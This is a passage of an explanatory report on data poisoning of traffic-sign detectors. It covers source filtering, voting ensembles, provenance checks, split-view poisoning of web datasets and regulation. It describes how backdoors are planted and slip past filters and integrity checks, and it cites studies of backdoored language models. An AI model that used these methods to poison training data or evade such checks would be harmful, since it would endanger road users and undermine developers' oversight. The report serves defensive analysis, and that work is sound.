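1. Measure the distance between every pair of sources.
2. For each source, count how many of the others lie within a threshold. The threshold adds together two allowances, one for each source in the pair, for how far chance alone could move a model's error on that many examples. It shrinks as the sources grow.
3. Keep the source if at least half of the others are within the threshold. Otherwise discard it.
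4. Merge the sources that remain and train on them in the ordinary way.

Suppose two of five sources are corrupt, and the filter keeps a source only if it has at least two neighbours among the other four. Each honest source has the other two honest sources as neighbours, so the filter very probably keeps all three. A corrupt source can have only one corrupt neighbour, so to stay it must also be close to at least one honest source. Every model therefore makes about as many errors on it as on honest data. Any corrupt data the filter lets through can't do much harm to the model's average error.

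Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method's error exceeds that of the best model by at most about

1/√(*km*) + *α*/√*m*

where *k* is the number of honest sources. The first term is the usual price of learning from a limited amount of honest data. The second is the price of the attack. The table uses sources of 10,000 examples each.

| Sources | Honest-data term | Attack term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
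| One clean source | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Five, none corrupt | 0.0045 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Five, one corrupt | 0.0050 | 0.0020 | 0.007 |
| Five, two corrupt | 0.0058 | 0.0040 | 0.010 |

With one corrupt source among the five, the developer still does better than with one clean source (0.007 against 0.010). With two corrupt sources, the advantage almost disappears. Konstantinov and colleagues take the formula as support for cooperation, since an honest party gains by pooling its data even if some of the other parties are dishonest. The filter doesn't need to know how many sources are corrupt, and the formula includes no penalty for using it when none are.

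The constants weaken this example, though. The full theorem multiplies the first term by 2 and the second by 6, while the same reasoning gives a single clean source a factor of 2. The upper limits then become 0.022 for five sources with one corrupt and 0.020 for one clean source. With ten sources and one corrupt, the limit falls to 0.013. Real training may do better than these limits, but five sources may be too few for the theorem to guarantee a gain.

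The formula also assumes that the attacker's choice of sources doesn't depend on the data. If the attacker inspects everyone's data before picking which suppliers to corrupt, the second term is larger, with the fourth root of *α* in place of *α*. For one corrupt source in five, the simplified total rises from 0.007 to 0.012. Konstantinov and colleagues believe this increase comes from their method of proof and not from the problem itself.

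### What merging throws away

Many developers merge all their data sources into one training set. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that merging removes the protection that several sources give against poisoning, even if the developer then uses a training method designed to resist bad data. Their proof depends on a rare kind of input.

Suppose one of the same five sources is corrupt and an eighth of all honest examples show a particular kind of sign. The four honest sources contain 40,000 examples, so about 5,000 show that sign. The attacker adds 5,000 examples of it to the corrupt source with the opposite label. After merging the sources, the developer has about 5,000 examples with each label, and no training method can do better than guess between them. If the developer had kept the sources separate, they would have seen four sources give one label and the fifth give the opposite.

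In such a case, the error exceeds *α*/(8(1 − *α*)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however many examples each source supplies. If one source in five is corrupt, this bound is 3.1%. The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that every merged dataset has this much error. But it rules out any general guarantee for merged data, and merging is the obvious way to use a second dataset.

Adding more sources doesn't fully solve the problem, even when they are kept separate. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that if the attacker always controls a fixed share *α* of the sources, there are situations where the error of any method stays above *α*/(8*m*) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, where *m* is the number of examples per source. This bound doesn't depend on the number of sources, so only more examples per source can lower it.

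For example, suppose 100 suppliers each provide 1,000 images, and 20 of the suppliers are corrupt. Stop signs half buried in snow are so rare that only 20 of the 80 honest suppliers have a picture of one. The attacker adds one such picture, without a label, to each of the 20 corrupt sets. The developer then has 20 suppliers that label the sign and 20 that don't. With 1,000 suppliers in the same proportions, the split would still be even, at 200 each. But if each of the original 100 suppliers collected 10,000 images, about 75 honest suppliers would have a picture of the snowy sign, against 20 corrupt ones.

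The error floor is only 0.0000025 when a fifth of the sources are corrupt and each contains 10,000 examples. It matters for rare situations but hardly affects everyday accuracy. Adding honest suppliers lowers the floor by reducing the corrupt share, which drops from 20% to 2% if one supplier is corrupt and the total grows from five to fifty.

### Honest sources that look corrupt

The theorem assumes that honest sources all draw from the same population. Road-sign data breaks this assumption, because developers often add a supplier to cover different roads.

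In the *TSCLIP* tests on unfamiliar countries, one network named 60.0% of German signs correctly but only 21.2% of American ones. This gap means the discrepancy distance between the two datasets is at least 0.39. The filter's threshold for sources of 10,000 examples is about 0.02, ignoring constants. The filter would therefore treat honest German and American data as too different from each other, and in a collection with one American supplier and four European ones it would probably discard the American data.

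Raising the threshold to 0.4 would let both in, but it would also let a supplier mislabel more than a third of its examples without standing out. The more variety a developer wants, the less the filter can catch, and the supplier that adds the most variety looks the most suspicious.

Konstantinov and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which honest sources differed, and both reached more pessimistic conclusions. Qiao (2018) allowed sources to have different inputs but assumed they all followed the same labelling rule. A developer could then learn a good model for each source despite the corrupt ones, but not one good model for all sources. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can raise the chance of any chosen bad outcome by an amount at least proportional to the share of sources it controls. A carmaker might respond by comparing only suppliers that film in the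 same country, but it would need at least three in each country to outnumber one corrupt supplier.

In 2019, Konstantinov and Lampert proposed training on a weighted combination of all the sources and comparing them with a subset of data that the developer already trusts. This method does not assume that most sources are honest, but it requires some data that is beyond suspicion.

### Why a small amount of poison passes the filter

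A backdoor is a difficult case for this theory even when every honest source comes from the same country. The guarantee covers average error, and a disappearance backdoor hardly affects the average because stop signs with the attacker's trigger almost never appear on ordinary roads. The guarantee can therefore hold for a model that misses every stop sign with the trigger, though Konstantinov and colleagues don't discuss this.

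The filter is also unlikely to detect the poison. If a supplier alters 50 of its 10,000 examples (0.5%), this can change any model's error rate on that source by at most 0.005. The threshold is about 0.02, so the altered source looks like the others. By the same simplified formula, each source would need more than 160,000 examples before the threshold dropped below 0.005.

The filter could also fail for large neural networks. A network large enough to memorise two datasets could label one perfectly and the other entirely wrongly, which would put the distance between any two honest sources near its maximum of 1. The threshold would have to be just as large to accept honest sources, so the filter would keep everything. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that, given enough examples, every model's measured error be close to its true error. Konstantinov and colleagues deliberately leave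 computational requirements out of their analysis and don't explain how to compute the distance for a real network. A developer could approximate it by training one model on each source and testing it on the others, but this could miss the poisoning because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

A poisoning rate of 0.5% in one source is concerning. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples in unbalanced datasets, reports preliminary tests in which altering 0.3% of an extremely unbalanced dataset gave an attack success rate above 95%. But if the developer merges equal amounts of data from five suppliers, the source's 50 altered examples make up only 0.1% of the combined data. Whether the attack still works depends on whether its success is determined by the share of poisoned examples or by their number.

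### Whether clean data dilutes poison

Until recently, most researchers working on large training sets assumed that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

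The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, and 100 were not. In the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When Souly and colleagues later fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

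The small stop-sign model from the poisoning section suggests why clean data does so little. An image without the trigger does not change the weight the model gives the trigger. In one pass through the data, 200 marked signs without labels therefore lower that weight by roughly the same total amount whether there are 1,000 or 100,000 other images. Clean data counteracts the poison only if it includes marked signs with correct labels.

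A second source can counteract the poisoning if it contains the trigger with correct labels. Suppose the tainted source has 200 marked signs without boxes and the clean source has 800 marked signs with boxes. The single score that best fits all the marked signs is then 0.80, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so the detector reports them. If the clean source has only 100 such signs, the best score is 0.33, and the detector misses them. A second source might therefore protect well against a trigger that occurs naturally, like the arrangements of everyday objects in CIS-BA, but hardly at all against a pattern the attacker invented.

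*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) reports similar evidence for CLIP-type models, which learn from images and their captions. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 examples or 3 million. With 75, it stayed equally strong up to about a million examples and then weakened. Enough clean data can therefore reduce the effect of a small amount of poison, but 3 million examples were not enough to do so against 300 poisoned images.

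Carlini and Terzis measured attack strength by how similarly the model represented two pictures with the trigger, because counting successful attacks would have taken far more computing. In a separate test that did count them, 300 poisoned images out of 3 million made the attack succeed half of the time. On the same captioned dataset, *CleanCLIP* (2023) found that 75 poisoned examples made the attack succeed about 95% of the time. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) kept the share of poisoned examples fixed while increasing the size of the dataset. The success rate rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then levelled off.

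The evidence is mixed. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, kept the poisoned share of the training set at 1% while varying the set's size, and found no consistent trend in attack success. Larger sets contained more poisoned images, so they should have been easier to attack if only that number mattered. Several of the benchmark's attacks use poisoned images that look normal and are correctly labelled, so they may follow a different pattern from a plain backdoor.

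The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor also varies between settings. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs that tried to plant one in a language model with 4 billion parameters. No run with 750 or fewer poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common at around 1,000. The runs used only 795 to 3,181 clean examples, so they provide little evidence about much larger datasets.

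*SilentCall* also found that clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. In runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary inputs. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, models tended to misbehave even without the trigger. A developer who adds a clean second source to a poisoned one may therefore make the backdoor harder to notice without removing it.

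A carmaker can't tell from these results how many poisoned stop signs an attack needs. Language models and models trained on captioned pictures differ greatly from detectors, and the missing-box attack has to compete with all the other background in an image. The experiments with CIS-BA and ShrinkBox changed the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned images rose together. Souly and colleagues say they tried only a narrow range of backdoors and that more complex behaviours might need more poison. Until someone repeats the test on a detector, it is safer to assume that adding a second supplier's data doesn't weaken the first one's poison.

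Clean data seems to help more when it comes last. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that had worked almost perfectly, though the speed varied with how the poison had been mixed in. In *CleanCLIP*, fine-tuning the image part of the model on clean labelled data removed the backdoor, whatever the number of poisoned examples. Dunnett's group found a disappearance backdoor in a detector harder to remove, but they used only 50 or 100 clean images. A developer who trusts one supplier more than another has some reason to train on that supplier's data last instead of shuffling the two together.

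### One model per source, and a vote

A developer can avoid the question of dilution by training a separate model on each supplier's images. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided a training set into *k* parts, trained a model on each part, and let the models vote on every test image. An altered example can affect only the model whose part contains it, so an attacker has to corrupt enough models to change the vote.

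This gives each test image a certificate, which is the number of changes to the training data that provably cannot alter the vote's outcome. If the winning class has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the certificate is (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2, rounded down, with one vote subtracted from the lead first if the runner-up would win a tie. The lead is divided by two because one corrupted model can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. With five models, a 5–0 vote survives two corrupted models, a 4–1 vote survives one, and a 3–2 vote survives none.

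Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part of the data with a hash function, a fixed calculation on its pixels, so their certificates are measured in numbers of examples. On the German traffic sign data, they could certify at least half of the test images against 20 added or deleted training images. Editing an image counts as one deletion and one addition, so this equals ten edited images. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can learn from all the images but use only the labels in its own part, and the certificate rises to 176 changed labels.

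A dishonest supplier could easily alter more than that, and a hash would spread its images across all the models. If the developer instead trains each model on a different supplier's data, a dishonest supplier can corrupt only one model, however many images it alters. Levine and Feizi didn't test this division, but their reasoning still applies because the certificate depends only on how many models an attacker can affect. Dividing the data this way works only if a supplier can't submit images under another's name.

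This example assumes, for illustration, that 250 poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor in any model, whatever the size of its training set. The table shows what happens when one of five equal suppliers is corrupt.

| Poisoned images from the corrupt supplier | One model on merged data | Five models, split by hash | Five models, one per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | no backdoor | none affected | none affected |
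| 1,000 | backdoor | none affected (200 each) | one affected, outvoted |
| 2,000 | backdoor | all five affected (400 each) | one affected, outvoted |

Splitting the training data by hash raises the number of poisoned images an attacker needs. Splitting it by supplier instead means the attacker must reach at least three suppliers, no matter how many images they poison.

Evidence from language models suggests that voting can protect against poisoning better than its certificate guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that inserts a chosen subject into a model's answers by altering 10% of the data recording which answers people prefer. A vote among 20 models cut the attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.5% for one subject and from 24.3% to 1.6% for another. If the split spread the poison evenly, each model's data was still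 10% poisoned but contained only a twentieth as many poisoned examples, which fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

Certificates are pessimistic partly because they treat a model as compromised if its training data contains even one altered example. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to calculate how much damage changed labels can actually do to an ensemble's vote.

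For a detector, the software would first have to match boxes from the five models and then decide how many must agree. If it requires three, an attacker has to corrupt three models either to hide a sign or to invent one. If it requires two, hiding a sign takes four corrupted models, but inventing one takes only two. A car should neither run a stop sign nor brake for nothing, so choosing this number is much like choosing a confidence threshold. These counts assume that every uncorrupted model detects the sign, which is less likely with smaller training sets.

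### What voting costs

Each of the five models is trained only on its own part of the data. If one model has a backdoor and each honest model independently detects a given sign 95% of the time, at least three of the four honest models detect it 98.6% of the time. If training on less data lowers each model's detection rate to 80%, that figure falls to 82%, compared with a 94% chance that at least three models detect the sign when all five are honest.

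Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied how much accuracy is lost when training data is divided among 3 to 16 models that vote, using 1.28 million small images from ImageNet. They conclude that developers can estimate how many models they can use without losing accuracy by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples the task needs. If a detector needs 10,000 stop signs to work well and the developer has 50,000, the limit is about five models.

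*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to get a given input right, then no method trained on *N* examples can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. With 50,000 examples in total and 5,000 needed, the limit would be of the order of ten. The conjecture is unproven and concerns individual examples, not whole suppliers, but it implies that the inputs that are hardest to learn are the most exposed. A stop sign in snow or at dusk needs more training data than one in sunlight, so fewer poisoned examples would be enough to make a model misclassify it.

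Splitting training data into too many partitions can reduce accuracy. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studied models that learn from networks of linked items. With more than about 30 partitions of the links, the vote did worse than an ordinary model that ignored the links. Extra training steps brought accuracy back to between 70% and 80% on most of the data. Using fewer partitions also has a drawback, because it lowers the maximum robustness that can be certified.

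Computing demands are less of an obstacle than some researchers have claimed. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) objects that voting can mean training, storing and running thousands of models, with thousands of times more data than one model needs. Wang and Feizi made the networks narrower as their number grew, since each had less to learn. All their voting groups then took less time to train than a single large network, 2.9 to 3.7 hours against 5.3. Running them was slower, as one network classified 50,000 images in 14.8 seconds, while four took 32.1 seconds and sixteen took 119.4. Doubling the running time would matter in a car that has to process many frames a second, though five models are far fewer than thousands.

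Splitting the data by supplier has a drawback that a random split avoids. With a hash, every model sees the same mixture of countries, cameras and weather, whereas a model trained on one supplier's data has the coverage gaps of a single source. A model trained on German roads may well misread an American sign, and if only two of the five suppliers filmed snow, three unpoisoned models could outvote the two that recognise a snowy stop sign. The variety that helps a merged model makes separate models disagree, and each vote lost from an unpoisoned model shrinks the certificate. A carmaker could reduce this problem by splitting only the labelling, with several contractors each labelling part of a shared and varied collection, though this would protect only against a dishonest contractor and not against altered images.

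Wang and Feizi mention another variant that trains each model on data from a different period, which limits an attacker who has only brief access to a supplier.

Voting also protects only against attacks that need poisoned training data. *TRS* (2021) notes that attacks often transfer between separately trained models, so one sticker may hide a sign from several of the models at once. The certificate guarantees only that the vote after poisoning matches the vote that clean data would have produced, so it doesn't help if the models trained on clean data would also have missed the sign.

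Starting all five models from the same pretrained weights undermines the vote in much the same way, because a backdoor in those weights that survives the later training will be in all five models.

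## What provenance checks catch and miss

Training one model per supplier protects a car only if the developer knows which supplier each image came from. The provenance of data is the record of where it came from, who handled it and whether it has changed. Provenance checks can expose changes made after an honest party recorded the data, but they can't show that the original record was true.

### Fingerprints and signatures

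A supplier might capture 1,000 stop-sign images, a contractor draw boxes around the signs, a host publish the dataset, and a carmaker download it to train a detector. Most of the checks along the way rely on a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short string called its fingerprint. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same fingerprint, but changing one pixel gives a completely different one. For SHA-256, the usual choice, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint.

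A developer can combine the fingerprints of many files into one. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), a preprint by the chief technology officer of a venture-capital firm, describes a way to do this for recordings of vehicle sounds. The software hashes each recording together with its label, then repeatedly hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs until only one, called the root, is left.

This toy example has four images, represented by the numbers 21, 45, 63 and 80. A label of 1 means "stop sign" and 0 means the label is missing. The rule for combining two numbers is to multiply the first by 31 and the second by 17, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97.

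| | All labels present | Third label deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Image 21 with its label | 86 | 86 |
| Image 45 with its label | 54 | 54 |
| Image 63 with its label | 30 | 13 |
| Image 80 with its label | 72 | 72 |
| First pair | 92 | 92 |
| Second pair | 20 | 75 |
| Root | 88 | 53 |

If the supplier published the root 88 and the carmaker's copy gives 53, somebody changed the data in between. The carmaker can then stop the training run, as Dahme's software does. But if an annotator left out the third label before the supplier hashed the data, both the supplier and the carmaker get 53, and the poisoned data passes the check.

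The toy example has only 97 possible roots, so an attacker could easily find another altered dataset with root 88. With SHA-256, finding one is computationally infeasible.

A dataset's fingerprint can reveal changes only to the files used to compute it. Driving datasets often store bounding boxes in a separate annotation file, so hashing only the images would not reveal that someone had deleted a label from that file.

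Publishing the root on the dataset's website doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the website, because they can replace the data and the root together. A digital signature protects against this attack. The supplier signs the root with a secret key, and customers check the signature with a matching public key that they received by some route other than the website. Without the secret key, the attacker can't sign a replacement root. A signed list of files and their fingerprints is called a signed manifest.

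### From the camera to the training run

Each step in the life of the batch has its own check.

| Step | Check | Tampering it exposes | Tampering that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | device signature | pixels edited after the camera took the picture | a scene that someone altered before filming |
| Labelling | labeller log | a box that an intruder deleted | a box that the annotator chose not to draw |
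| Publication | signed manifest | files that someone swapped, added or removed on the host's server | poison already present when the supplier signed |
| Download | hash comparison | a copy that differs from the published one | poison in the published version |
| Training | lineage record | an unapproved dataset or starting model | a backdoor in an approved one |

The camera could use its own secret key to sign each image's fingerprint, together with the time and place, when it takes the image. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes attackers who poison data by intercepting the data pipeline during collection. The signature would expose images that such an attacker altered between the car and the supplier's server.

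Legitimate edits also break a device signature, because resizing a picture or blurring a face changes the file. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that whoever edits the data sign the change and that the developer store the edited version as a new entry documenting it. The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed metadata that track a media file's origin and edits, but acknowledge that this metadata alone cannot establish whether the content is true.

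During labelling, a log records which account drew, moved or deleted each bounding box. If the software lets people add entries but never alter them, an intruder can't hide a deletion. A dishonest annotator can still leave a box out, which creates no entry, so the log also needs to record who marked the image as finished.

The log also limits how much one account can do unnoticed. If 15 annotators, the number at Mapillary, were assigned images at random, each would handle about 67 of the 1,000 stop signs. An attacker with one account therefore could not remove 200 boxes, and an investigator could use the log to find every image that account had touched.

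The carmaker verifies the manifest again when the training program opens the data. If this check fails, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database. The carmaker then writes a lineage record, which lists the fingerprints of the training data and of any earlier model the new one started from. If the carmaker learns years later that a supplier sold poisoned images, it can use these records to find every model trained on them or built from a model that was. It would still have to retrain or withdraw those models.

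### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

The case for hashes is strongest at the download step, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Some image datasets are so large that their publishers distribute only a list of web addresses with captions or labels. Each developer then downloads the images, sometimes years later. Domain names expire in the meantime, and anyone who buys one can serve a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different images.

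They looked up every domain in ten such datasets and priced the ones for sale. The last column gives a minimum.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

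Older datasets are more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already hosted on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of the datasets, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M.

That is far more than an attacker might need. Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a CLIP-type model on the altered dataset. An attacker could not change the captions, so the researchers picked web addresses whose captions already suited the purpose. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. In a separate test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent more than 90% of the time.

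The attack also works only if people still download the datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned the same domains could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier poisoning and found none. The one suspicious domain in Conceptual Captions belonged to a speculator serving advertisements.

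Carlini and colleagues propose that publishers add the SHA-256 hash of each image to the dataset's list, so that download software can discard any image that doesn't match. The older face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already included hashes, but almost none of the download scripts checked them. After the researchers warned the publishers, image hashes were added to six of the ten datasets, including Conceptual Captions and four LAION collections. Carlini and colleagues also added a verification option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged. According to a later revision of their paper, three large datasets released after the warning, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes.

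The check also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 originals. Websites had probably just done routine resizing or re-encoding on most of the other 1.8 million, since the search for attacks had found nothing. A developer who enforced the check would lose 62% of the images still online. If a list of stop-sign pictures changed at the same rate, only about 380 of every 1,000 images still online would pass, which would give a developer short of stop signs a strong reason to switch the check off.

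A perceptual hash stays the same when an image is resized slightly, so checking against one would keep more images than requiring an exact match. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches a perceptual hash. Publishers can avoid both problems by hosting the images themselves, though storage costs, privacy and copyright often rule this out.

Carlini and colleagues describe a related attack on datasets built from scheduled copies of a site the public can edit, such as Wikipedia. An attacker who knows when the copying software will reach a page can edit it just beforehand, and the copy keeps the edit even after volunteers undo it on the site. By a conservative estimate, attackers could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. Hashes don't help, because the poisoned copy is the official one. Holding each copy back for a day before release would help, because editors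 on English Wikipedia undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

The German and American sign datasets come as files from one host, so nobody can poison them by buying a domain. Web-scale datasets affect stop-sign recognition mainly through pretrained weights and through merged collections that draw on internet images, such as TS-1M. An open platform for street photographs that released copies on a fixed schedule could also be open to the attack described for Wikipedia, in which someone makes a malicious edit just before a copy is taken. Moderators might find a doctored photograph harder to spot than a vandalised article.

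### When the scene itself is false

Camera signatures, honest labellers and unbroken hash chains don't protect training data if the attacker changes the street itself. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Bait and Switch*, using a traffic-light classifier in the driving simulator CARLA. The classifier had been trained in one simulated town and was only 65.5% accurate in another. Retraining it there on clean recordings raised its accuracy to 98.3%.

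The attacker controls electronic billboards near some of the 37 traffic lights in the second town. While the training car collects data, each billboard shows the picture assigned to the light's current colour. Human labellers record the true colour, so every label is correct, but the classifier learns to treat the pictures as evidence of the light's colour. Once the trained cars are on the road, the attacker changes which picture goes with which colour.

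| Lights with billboards during training | Accuracy after the switch |
|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% |
| 37 of 37 | 34% |

The cleanly retrained classifier kept its 98.3% accuracy on test images that included the billboards, so the billboards alone did no harm. The damage also spread beyond the poisoned junctions, with accuracy falling to 85% when the billboards were at three lights in training and at other lights in testing. Retraining only about the last fifth of the network's weights reduced the harm. With 18 lights affected, accuracy at those lights was 74%, compared with 62% when Patel and colleagues retrained all the weights.

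The experiment tested a classifier in a simulator, and its numbers don't carry over directly to stop signs. A picture beside a traffic light can match the light's colour in training and contradict it later, but a stop sign always means the same thing. An attacker who put a cue beside a few stop signs and later removed it would achieve little, since the model would have learned most stop signs without the cue. The attacker would have to put the cue in most of the places where a supplier films to make the model depend on it, as the small model described earlier could depend on the setting. Reaching most of those places is easier when one supplier films all its stop signs in one town.

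The MIRAGE attack on laser-scanner data is closer to the stop-sign problem, because its attacker attaches a cue to one kind of object and later uses it on another. The provenance records would be perfect in that attack too. They help only after someone has noticed the fault and wants to remove every image that a given car took at a given junction.

### Authorised suppliers and inherited weights

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved the data, but not that the holder is honest or is still the supplier. Someone who steals the key can sign poisoned data that passes every check until the supplier notices and tells customers to reject the key.

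Signatures do not protect against an annotation company that mislabels the data itself. If the company labels trucks as cars and then signs its work, the signature is valid but the labels are wrong. Signatures protect the later steps from outsiders. Dahme's *Poisoned Acoustics* nevertheless concludes that hashes and signatures are the only reliable defences, even though the attackers it considers include a compromised annotation company and a malicious insider.

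Dahme's experiment also calls for caution. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars reportedly made the model take 95.7% of trucks for cars, with overall accuracy unchanged at 87.6%. The rate was no higher with 192 changed labels, which is more than the roughly 182 truck recordings in the training set, so something in the reported figures must be wrong. Even so, trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so a model that misread every one of them would lose at most 2.7 points of accuracy. If stop signs make up a similarly small share of a sign dataset, overall accuracy will not reveal a problem with them either.

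A dishonest supplier could also send poisoned files to one customer and clean files to everyone else, with a valid signature on both. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing the fingerprints in an open log, modelled on the logs that browsers use to check website certificates, so that each customer could see whether its copy matches everyone else's. A dishonest supplier would then have to send the poisoned files to every customer, which gives more people the chance to notice.

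Provenance records also help a developer who relies on several suppliers to outvote a corrupt one. If the records name subcontractors, the developer can see when, for example, one company labelled the images for three of its five suppliers, and can count those three as one data source.

Pretrained weights are harder to trace. A hash confirms that the downloaded file is the one its publisher released, but does not show what the network learned. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its guide to attacks on machine learning that backdoors in pretrained models can survive later fine-tuning. If the publisher kept its training data private, the lineage record ends at the weights. The agencies' joint 2025 guidance recommends asking the publisher to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. Because the statement covers only known material, a publisher who missed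 the poisoned data could sign it in good faith.

No check on data or weights prevents a hiding attack on an unpoisoned model, so a carmaker with complete, truthful records for every training image could still sell a car that misses a stop sign with a printed sticker on it. NIST treats these attacks separately from poisoning and considers three defences the most promising, all applied to the model: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (combining the model's answers over many noisy copies of an image) and formal verification (proving mathematically that small changes cannot alter the output). Each reduces accuracy, requires more computing power or does both.

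Publishing provenance could even help this attacker slightly. If a carmaker made its manifest public, anyone could hash the images in the open datasets to find out which ones the carmaker used, then train a surrogate on them. A carmaker can avoid this by showing its manifest only to auditors.

### What rules and guidance require

In voluntary guidelines finalised in 2025, NIST recommends access controls, data cleaning and provenance checks against poisoning. It has the developer first remove suspicious examples, then protect the cleaned dataset with integrity checks. This order matters because hashing a poisoned dataset preserves the poisoned examples, as in the worked example above. Even so, NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

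The May 2025 guidance from the US agencies and their partners is more concrete. It recommends hashes on raw data, signatures on every revision, a signed ledger that nobody can rewrite, and certification by suppliers. It also adopts the remedies that Carlini and colleagues proposed, and adds that publishers should periodically download their own lists to check for changes. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. It doesn't mention carmakers, although they could also follow the guidance.

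Two pieces of advice from NSA, CISA and FBI are poorly suited to backdoors. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them, but mixing in more clean text made little difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in language models. The agencies also advise treating gradual changes in a model's performance as natural drift and abrupt ones as a sign of attack, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of change.

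For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). One clause covers the life of a dataset, from safety analysis and requirements through design and verification to maintenance. According to the introduction, AI varies too much and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so a carmaker must build its own argument that the AI in a given vehicle is safe. Following the specification is voluntary.

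According to ISO's summary, the specification covers unsafe behaviour that results from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. The summary doesn't list deliberate attacks. A check for missing stop-sign labels could find malicious omissions as well as careless ones, but a developer who expects only carelessness might check only a small random sample and miss the malicious ones.

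ISO marked the specification "to be revised" in February 2026, and in March it marked the proposal for a second part, on general requirements, as abandoned. As of May 2026, the German standards institute DIN still listed the December 2024 ISO edition as current.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets data and security requirements for high-risk AI systems, but they do not apply directly to cars. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage their training data properly, including its origin and how they collected it. Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 2 exempts products under certain older EU laws from most of the Act, including the laws on type approval, the process by which authorities clear a vehicle model for sale. Articles 107 and 109 instead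 amend the vehicle laws to require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules on AI safety components in vehicles. Whether a carmaker must document the sources of its stop-sign images therefore depends on how the Commission writes those rules.

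## Searching data and trained models for poison

Poisoned data can carry a valid signature, so a developer also needs ways to find the poison. A carmaker that trains its own detector can search the training set, the trained model and the images that reach the car's camera. One that buys a finished detector has no training set to examine, and if the supplier keeps the weights private, the carmaker can only run images through the detector and check its output.

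### Auditing the labels

When an attacker deletes a stop sign's label, the sign is still visible in the image, so a label audit can find the deletion. The developer runs a second detector over the training images, and a person checks every stop sign it finds that the dataset doesn't record.

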